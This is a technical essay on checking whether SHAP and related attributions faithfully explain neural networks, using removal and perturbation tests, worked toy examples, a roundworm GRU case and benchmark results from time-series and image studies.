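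Take the earlier model whose memory fades by half at each step, and which turned the input 4, 0, 2, 0 into the output 4, 2, 3, 1.5. Removing the whole input lowers the output by exactly these amounts. Now imagine a mistaken explanation that credits every output to the input at the same step. Its attributions are also 4, 2, 3, 1.5, so it passes, although the input is zero at steps 2 and 4. Zeroing only the first step exposes it:

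| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output without the input at step 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Actual drop | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop implied by the correct SHAP values | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drop implied by the mistaken explanation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the roundworm networks, a good first test would be to replace AVBR's current only between steps 150 and 199, just before it switches off and the voltage of DB1 falls. The analyst would run the network over the whole sequence and subtract the new prediction from the original. The analyst would then compare the difference at each output step with the sum of the SHAP values that link AVBR in this window to that step.

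Before step 150 the change must be exactly zero, since a GRU can't use later inputs, so any other result points to a software error. The analyst also has to follow the change well beyond the end of the window, because the hidden state carries it forward. If an update gate stays at 0.02, an entry of the hidden state keeps 98% of its old value at each step, which leaves half of the effect after 34 steps and 13% after 100. The real decay could be slower, since the candidate for the new state also depends on the old one. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) accounts for such delays by summing an observation's effects over a fixed number of later predictions. If the length of the network's memory is unknown, it seems safer to choose that number after seeing how long the change takes to die away.

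Replacing an input with zeros would again measure something different from SHAP, so the comparison needs replacement currents from the 20 training sequences. Covering all four inputs with 50-step windows takes 4 × 20 = 80 windows, or 80 × 20 = 1,600 runs per test sequence, which still takes little compute.

Windows can be redundant, just as inputs can. If a pulse lasts from step 100 to step 199 and either half is enough to raise the output, removing only one half won't change the output. An analyst who finds a mismatch should therefore remove neighbouring windows together before concluding that the explanation is unfaithful. The analyst can also calculate SHAP values for the windows, but 80 windows have 2⁸⁰ subsets, so this requires sampling. *GroupSegment-SHAP* samples random orders for groups of inputs over segments of time.

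*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends turning a window's value into a curve by dividing it equally among the window's steps. If a 50-step window has a value of 0.1, each step gets 0.002. Copying 0.1 to every step would make the window's total 5.

### Is it circular to check SHAP by removal?

SHAP values are averages of what happens when inputs are missing, so one could object that testing them by removing inputs only compares SHAP with itself. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, arguing that removing an input and measuring the change is itself an attribution method, so a removal test measures how similar two methods are, not how faithful they are.

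They support this with an experiment on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared three explanation methods by changing words according to each method's scores and measuring the effect on the prediction. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg by replacing it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE by covering the other words with padding. Higher numbers are better:

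| Change made in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Cover unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method scores best on the test that most resembles it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves that removing inputs one at a time yields the best possible score on two common removal metrics.

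This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that SHAP is better than a method that defines importance differently. The question about the roundworm curves is narrower. DeepSHAP estimates SHAP values without running the network on mixtures of test and reference currents. Running the network on those mixtures tests whether the estimates match the SHAP values.

Attributions can fail checks of this general kind. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. In one of its two settings, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effects and −0.05 for their direction. The agreement would have been far better if intervening on the model merely repeated the SHAP calculation.

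The objection does hold for the exact values from the sixteen subsets. Testing them on the same sixteen subsets would be circular, because they couldn't fail. The objection is also a good reason to fix the replacement value before seeing the results, since Ju and colleagues show how easily that choice can determine the outcome.

The circularity objection is weak for a plain statement such as "the network's prediction for DB1 depends on AVBR". The statement is about what happens to the prediction when AVBR changes, and the most direct way to test it is to change AVBR and look at the prediction.

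### Removing an input and training again

Some ablation studies remove an input from the data and train a new network without it, which can give the opposite result from removing the input in the original network. Suppose that the true output equals *x*₁, that *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁, and that the trained network returns *x*₁. Setting *x*₁ to zero in this network makes its output zero. A new network trained without *x*₁ would learn to use *x*₂ and predict perfectly, even though the original network depends entirely on *x*₁. *Explaining by Removing* notes that the predictions of separately trained models are not based on the original model.

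Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, used both retraining and SHAP. Their network predicts how weather systems too small for a coarse climate model carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down over the Gulf Stream region. They trained networks on different sets of inputs and found that adding vertical wind speed to all the others improved performance by about 20%. Inputs that describe whether horizontal winds spread out or converge also helped a lot. But in the network trained on all the inputs, the SHAP values were fairly small for vertical wind speed and extremely small for the spreading of the winds.

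Ismaili and colleagues say the average for vertical wind speed is small because it is concentrated in rare storms, which make up 0.3% of the samples. For the spreading winds, they suspect that the full network relies on moisture and vertical wind speed instead, because these carry much of the same information. If so, both results are correct. Retraining showed that the spreading winds are informative, and SHAP showed that this network makes little use of them. Removing them from the trained network would test the SHAP result.

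Retraining can still provide evidence that an existing network uses an input, if that network is accurate. When Mestre trained new roundworm networks without the AVB inputs, most of their predictions for DB1 and VB1 were poor. This suggests that the PLM inputs do not contain the missing information, in which case any network that predicts these two voltages accurately must use the AVB inputs. But the argument applies equally to every accurate network, so it can't show how much Zenário's network for DB1 relies on each of AVBL and AVBR, or at which moments.

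## Perturbation tests and what they have found on time series

A perturbation test alters a model's inputs and scores how closely the resulting change in output matches the change implied by an explanation. Researchers mostly use these scores to rank explanation methods, but they can also use them to check the explanation of a single network. Some scores use only the explanation's ranking of the inputs, while others use the attribution values themselves, which affects the errors each score can detect.

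### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

A deletion test removes the inputs one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the prediction has moved after each removal. An insertion test starts with every input removed, restores them in the same order, and records how far the prediction still is from its original value. If *T*ₖ stands for the *k* highest-ranked inputs, the two curves are

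$$D(k) = \big|f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k)\big| \qquad\qquad I(k) = \big|f(x) - f(\text{only } T_k)\big|$$

With a good ranking, the deletion curve rises quickly and the insertion curve falls quickly. (For classifiers, researchers usually plot the probability of the predicted class instead, which turns both curves upside down.)

Take the model 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*, with all inputs equal to 1 and zero as the replacement value, so that the output is 7:

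| Order | Deletion curve | Mean | Insertion curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 4, 6, 7 | 5.67 | 3, 1, 0 | 1.33 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 1, 3, 7 | 3.67 | 6, 4, 0 | 3.33 |
| Average over all orders | 2.33, 4.67, 7 | 4.67 | 4.67, 2.33, 0 | 2.33 |

The last row gives the usual control, a comparison with removing the inputs in random order. Almost any prediction changes once enough inputs are missing, so a rising deletion curve alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Researchers therefore report the gap between the two curves, which is 1 for both tests here.

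Infidelity, which Yeh and co-authors introduced in 2019, uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. For attributions in units of the output, such as SHAP values, one can write it as

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j - \big[f(x) - f(x_{-R})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here *R* is a randomly chosen group of inputs, and *x*₋ᵣ is the input with that group replaced. The sum is the drop that the explanation implies, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower score is better. The score depends on how the analyst draws the groups and on the replacement value, so any report of the score should state both.

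### Errors that a ranking hides

In the two-input model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, both inputs average zero, so setting one to zero is suitable for comparison with the SHAP values. The table adds a fifth explanation, a copying explanation that gives 90% of the output to *x*₁ instead of 10%. The deletion column shows the average change after removing the input with the larger absolute attribution at each step. The last column shows infidelity when *R* is always a single input.

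| Explanation | Correlations with the output | Change after first deletion | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 0.894 and 0.447 | 2 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0.447 and 0.894 | 1 | 5 |
| Copying, 10% and 90% | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Noise | 0 and 0.913 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Copying, 90% and 10% | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Random order | – | 1.5 | – |

The error is the same size whichever input we remove. The two curves in each explanation sum to the output, so an error in one comes with an equal and opposite error in the other.

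The squared error ranks the exact explanation first and clearly penalizes all the others, whereas agreement with the output ranks both copying explanations first. In the deletion test, three of the four wrong explanations do worse than a random order. However, the 90% copying explanation gets a perfect score, because *x*₁ does have the larger effect at every step. This explanation gives *x*₂ an effect of −0.1 on the output at step 2, when the actual effect is +1. The deletion test uses only the ranking by absolute size, so a good score can't confirm signs or heights.

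When inputs interact, as in the earlier example of a maximum, even exact SHAP values have some infidelity.

### Thirty sales forecasts

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (September 2026), Kechyn applied deletion and insertion to a network that predicts the sales of one item in one shop of the grocery chain Corporación Favorita for the next 16 days. Its input is the previous 90 days of sales and a record of the days the item was on promotion. The network is convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters along the signal, and the same network is used for all 174,685 combinations of shop and item.

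Kechyn drew 30 of these series at random, without weighting them by sales or promotion frequency. For each series, Kechyn removed and restored the inputs, first in order of attribution and then in random order.

| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap to random order | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Standard deviation across series | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Mean gap with five different draws of reference data | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.269 to 0.284 |
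| *p*-value | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

The attributions clearly beat a random order on average, and the draw of reference data made little difference. The average covers 30 of the 174,685 series, and its precision depends mainly on the number of series sampled, not on their share of the total.

The gaps vary widely between series, though. If they are roughly normally distributed, the attribution order did worse than random for about 18% of the 30 series on deletion (five or six series) and 27% on insertion (about eight). Kechyn warns against concluding that every series is explained equally well. A shop manager who wants to understand one forecast would need the test result for that forecast.

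It is also unclear which attributions passed. Kechyn's main proposal is a decomposition that starts with all inputs replaced, reveals groups such as the recent trend and the promotions in one fixed order, and credits each group with the resulting change. The contributions add up to the forecast minus the starting prediction in any order, but Kechyn acknowledges that a different order can shift the credit. The deletion and insertion tests rank single positions in the input, and their results depend on a random draw of SHAP reference data. The ranking therefore seems to come from a gradient-based SHAP estimate that Kechyn used for individual days. If so, the good result supports that estimate more than the decomposition.

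### Rankings that ignore the model

A random order is a weak baseline in forecasting because recent values usually matter most. Ranking the days from newest to oldest, which requires no knowledge of the network, would probably do better.

Something like this may explain a striking result in Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*. They explained MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, by ranking the last 128 values of its input for each of 72 future steps. Their test replaced the highest-ranked values with the dataset's average. A future step passed if its forecast changed by a minimum amount and by clearly more than it did in control runs, which replaced random or low-ranked values. The percentages of steps that passed were:

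| Explanation | Weather | Exchange rates | Influenza | Electrical transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic flow (their method) | 96.3 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 99.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 99.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 83.8 |
| Random | 7.4 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 13.9 |

Semantic flow measures how much the model's internal representation changes as its input window moves forward by one step. The score of the value *j* steps back is

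$$\text{score}_h(j) = w_h(0)\,m_{t-1} + w_h(1)\,m_{t-2} + \dots + w_h(j-1)\,m_{t-j}$$

where *m* is the size of each change and *w*ₕ is a positive weight that depends on how far ahead the forecast is. No term can be negative, so the running total never falls as *j* grows, and the last step of the method preserves the order. The formula therefore ranks the values in the same order for every input and every model, from one end of the window to the other. (Read literally, it puts the oldest value first. The example map in the paper puts the most weight on recent values, so the indexing in the code probably runs the other way.)

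If the code otherwise matches the formula, the explanation that scored best on weather and exchange rates simply ranks recent values as most important. That may well be true of MOMENT, but the ranking would have been the same for a model that relied on last week's values, so the high score is not evidence that the method detected anything about MOMENT. Ranking values from newest to oldest would be a useful second control in any test on forecasts.

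Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues report a milder case, from classification, in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (November 2026). Their model cuts a signal into segments, matches each segment to a small vocabulary of typical patterns, and passes the matches to a small classifier. They ranked the segments by how closely each one fits its nearest pattern, deleted the best-fitting ones first, and measured the loss of accuracy. On motion data from phones, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.418 for this ranking and 0.411 for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. On brain recordings, their ranking had the lowest area of all, 0.804. Their ranking and GradientSHAP beat random deletion on both datasets, whereas TimeX and TimeX++, two methods designed for time series, did not.

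How well a segment fits its nearest pattern does not depend on the classifier, so any classifier trained on the same patterns would receive the same ranking. This ranking still did about as well as one that took the classifier into account.

### Results for gated networks

Some of these benchmarks bear on DeepSHAP, the method behind the roundworm curves, because they include DeepLIFT, on which it is built. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *InterpretTime*, compared six explanation methods on three kinds of classifier. They replaced the most relevant points with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's score. The areas under the resulting curves, averaged over three artificial datasets, include the following, where higher is better:

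| Explanation | Convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.879 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 0.707 | 0.883 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.816 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.630 | 0.403 | 0.435 |
| Random | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0.301 |

DeepLIFT matched integrated gradients on the convolutional network but did much worse than it on the LSTM, which, like a GRU, multiplies signals by gates. That fits Ancona and colleagues' warning about such multiplications.

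KernelSHAP barely beat a random ranking on the first two networks, although it and Shapley value sampling are both ways of estimating SHAP values. Its low scores are therefore probably due to poor estimates, perhaps from too few samples, and not to a flaw in the definition of SHAP. A perturbation test can reveal this kind of failure, which could easily be missed in a plot of the attribution curves over the output.

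Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) ran a similar comparison on single-layer GRUs in *TIMING*. One task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would die. They removed 50 points one at a time and added up the changes in the predicted probabilities, a score they call cumulative prediction difference. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, GradientSHAP 0.327 and DeepLIFT only 0.142. But DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both scored 0.196 on an artificial dataset, so DeepLIFT does not always do worse on a GRU.

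These networks are classifiers and are much larger than Zenário's, which predict a voltage with four hidden units. The results are still a good reason to run a removal test on the roundworm curves instead of relying on DeepSHAP's reputation.

### Altered inputs that the network has never seen

The main objection to perturbation tests is that removing inputs can create signals unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was removed. Suppose a network has only received values of *x*₂ between 1 and 3, and *x*₂ doesn't affect its output in that range, but the output falls by 5 when *x*₂ is 0. Setting *x*₂ to zero would make it look important, although it has no influence on predictions for realistic inputs.

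Hooker and co-authors proposed a remedy in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs of every training and test example with the explanation method under study.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the inputs in all of these examples.
3. Train a new network on the altered training data.
4. Measure how much less accurate the new network is than the original.

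The new network is trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. But as Turbé and colleagues object, and ROAR's originators acknowledged, the new network may recover the missing information from other inputs, a weakness ROAR shares with other retraining experiments. If one input duplicates another and the original network never used the duplicate, ROAR would give a correct explanation a poor score, because the new network could use the duplicate instead.

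Researchers can also include altered inputs when they train the network they want to explain, as Hertel and colleagues did with SHAPformer. The test then doesn't apply to existing networks trained in the ordinary way. This approach would suit the roundworm unusually well because the simulator can produce the correct voltage for each altered input. For example, researchers could run the simulator without current into AVBR and add the results to the training data, so that the test would use the kinds of input the network was trained on.

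A random-order control partly addresses the objection without retraining. Turbé and colleagues replaced the selected points with noise in one version of their test and shuffled them in time in another. In both, altering the most relevant points lowered the score more than altering the same number of random points did. If the score fell only because the altered inputs were strange to the model, the choice of points should not matter.

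This argument is incomplete because the most relevant points often lie next to each other. Altering one long stretch of a signal disturbs it differently from altering fifty scattered points, and either change could make the signal less like the data a given network was trained on. A fairer control would alter stretches of the same lengths at other times.

Repeating a test with several replacement values shows whether the result depends on which one is used. Jang and colleagues did this on six real datasets, using zero and the average value. Their own method, TIMING, came first or tied for first every time, but the order of the methods below it was less stable. On the hospital data, integrated gradients scored slightly lower than GradientSHAP with averages (0.243 against 0.250) but higher with zeros (0.549 against 0.522). Both scores more than doubled with zeros, so it makes little sense to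 compare scores from studies that use different replacement values.

### When the true location is known

The replacement value can also change which predictions seem well explained. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, trained classifiers on artificial signals of 150 steps. Each signal was noise with a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend added at a random position. In four datasets this pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long.

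Because Baer and colleagues had inserted the patterns themselves, they could score an explanation in two ways. The location score measured how well the highest attributions coincided with the pattern. For the degradation score, they removed time steps once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and measured how much more the first order lowered the predicted probability.

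In most datasets, the two scores were higher for different classes. The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Across individual signals, the rank correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

The replacement value mattered as well. For one classifier trained on trends of different lengths, integrated gradients had these degradation scores:

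| Replacement | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Zero | 0.066 | 0.404 |

Baer and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret perturbation scores with care, because the scores may not show whether an explanation has found the distinguishing pattern. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the scores were wrong about the classifiers. The location score is based on the assumption that a classifier uses the whole pattern and nothing else, but Baer and colleagues note that a classifier might use only the points where a level changes.

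In the datasets where the classes differ in length, a classifier can recognise a short pattern partly by what is missing after it ends. A faithful explanation for class 0 might then highlight steps outside the pattern, which would be counted as mistakes in the location score. In these datasets the degradation test also removed 30 steps from signals in class 0 and 60 from signals in class 1, so the two averages do not cover the same range of removals.

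The location score describes the data, while the degradation score describes the classifier's behaviour. The correlations between them are too low for either to replace the other, even on signals with a single pattern and classifiers that were nearly always more than 90% accurate.

### Different scores, different winners

Scores that all measure a model's behaviour can disagree too. Suppose a model adds four contributions, +4, +3, −4 and −2, to give an output of 1, and an explanation reports all four correctly. To test the explanation, we have to pick the two "most important" inputs, either by signed value (+4 and +3) or by absolute size (+4 and −4).

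| Test | Highest signed values | Largest absolute values | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both together: change in output | 7 | 0 | Signed |
| Keep only these two: distance from original output | 6 | 1 | Absolute |
| Remove one at a time and add up the changes | 7 | 8 | Absolute |

The explanation is perfect in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the ranking rule and the test. Removing +4 and −4 together changes nothing because the two effects cancel.

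Jang and colleagues found the same reversal on the hospital data. When they removed 10% of the points at once, integrated gradients did much better with signed values, which left 85.5% of the predictions unchanged, than with absolute values, which left 97.4% unchanged. When they removed 50 points one at a time, absolute values did better, with a cumulative prediction difference of 0.342 against 0.248. Of 14 methods, ContraLSP had the best result when they removed 20% of the points together, but the lowest cumulative prediction difference.

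They prefer the cumulative score because effects cannot cancel in it. But they acknowledge that an order that alternates between inputs that raise the output and inputs that lower it can inflate the score, because the score adds up every movement of the prediction.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, tested explanations of electricity forecasts on five networks. They masked the top 5% to 15% of the inputs and measured how far the forecast moved, then repeated the test masking everything except the top inputs. For three of the five networks, integrated gradients did best on the first test and worst on the second. A ranking by signed values could produce this pattern, as in the table above. So could inputs that matter only in combination, because removing one destroys the effect but keeping only one does not preserve it.

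In the experiments by Li and colleagues, attention weights did better than integrated gradients on the weather data by two measures, with a pass rate of 54.2% against 48.5% and an average forecast change of 0.092 against 0.067. They did worse on a third measure, which subtracts the change after removing the lowest-ranked values, scoring −0.005 against 0.048. The negative score means that removing the values attention ranked lowest moved the forecast slightly more than removing the ones it ranked highest, which the first two measures do not show.

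The best explanation method also varied between networks in *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026), which applied explanation methods to five large pretrained models that classify recordings of brain activity. Ma and Wang ranked the electrodes by attribution and correlated this ranking with the drop that followed when they replaced each electrode's signal in turn with its average. For recordings labelled normal, the correlation for occlusion was 0.991 on one model and −0.412 on another.

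The negative value is surprising because occlusion is itself a removal method and should do well on a removal test. The two removals presumably differed in some detail, such as how much of the signal they covered at once, and on that model the difference was enough to reverse the ranking. Ma and Wang suggest that low scores on two of the models may reflect weaker performance on the task, since attributions can only be faithful if the model has learned meaningful patterns. This seems mistaken, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on meaningless patterns would show those patterns.

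Sarpong and Commey observe that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. This is unsurprising given the examples above, and it suggests choosing a score that fits the claim being tested. The claim behind an attribution curve is that an input raised or lowered the output by a certain amount at a certain time. Infidelity tests the amount, whereas deletion, insertion and their variants mostly test the order of importance.

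### Explanations trained to score well

If a score defines faithfulness, one can also train an explanation to maximise that score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) does this for image classifiers. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second neural network to rank an image's pixels. During training, the method keeps the top *k* pixels for a random *k*, replaces the rest, and adjusts the ranking so that the classifier stays confident in its original answer. Averaged over many values of *k*, this maximises the area under the insertion curve.

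They tested it on 1,000 images and four classifiers, against eight other methods. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area, using the predicted probability. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, and came first on three of the classifiers. On the fourth it came fifth. To see whether the replacement value mattered, they repeated the test on one classifier:

| Explanation | Zero | Blur | Noise |
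|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The order is the same in every column, which gives the comparison some support. But Ra-NEM was trained with noise, zeros and blurring, so none of the three is a new perturbation for it. Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM needed to replace the fewest pixels to change a classifier's answer, a measure closely related to deletion.

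After such training, a high score means that Ra-NEM is good at finding a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident when the rest of the image is missing. For some purposes that is what people want to know, but it need not show what the classifier relied on when it had the whole image. If either of two regions would be enough on its own, ranking one far below the other can still give an excellent insertion curve. The shape of the remaining patch might also raise the score, since a bird-shaped hole in a black mask looks like a bird. Ra-NEM's rankings changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so they do depend on the classifier, but that result doesn't rule out either problem.

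Their theory links the best insertion score to the best set of pixels of every size, provided that each best set contains all the smaller best sets. They consider this condition unrealistic for many models. It fails, for example, when the output is *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*x*₃, all inputs equal 1, and removed inputs are replaced with zero. The best single input to keep is *x*₃, which gives an output of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for all three inputs. The best pair is *x*₁ and *x*₂, which gives 1.

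| Order | Outputs during insertion | Mean (higher is better) | Outputs during deletion | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0.6, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.93 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 0, 0.6, 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

The first order has the best possible insertion score, and the second has the best possible deletion score. The exact SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so *x*₃ ranks first. Training a method only on deletion would therefore move it away from the correct SHAP ranking.

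Møller and colleagues point out that Ra-NEM's values are meaningful only as a ranking and do not reflect how much the prediction would change. Infidelity therefore can't be used to check them, and a similar method for signals would not produce attribution curves with meaningful heights. A biologist could use it to learn which stretches of current are enough to reproduce a voltage, but not how much AVBR added to the voltage at step 200.
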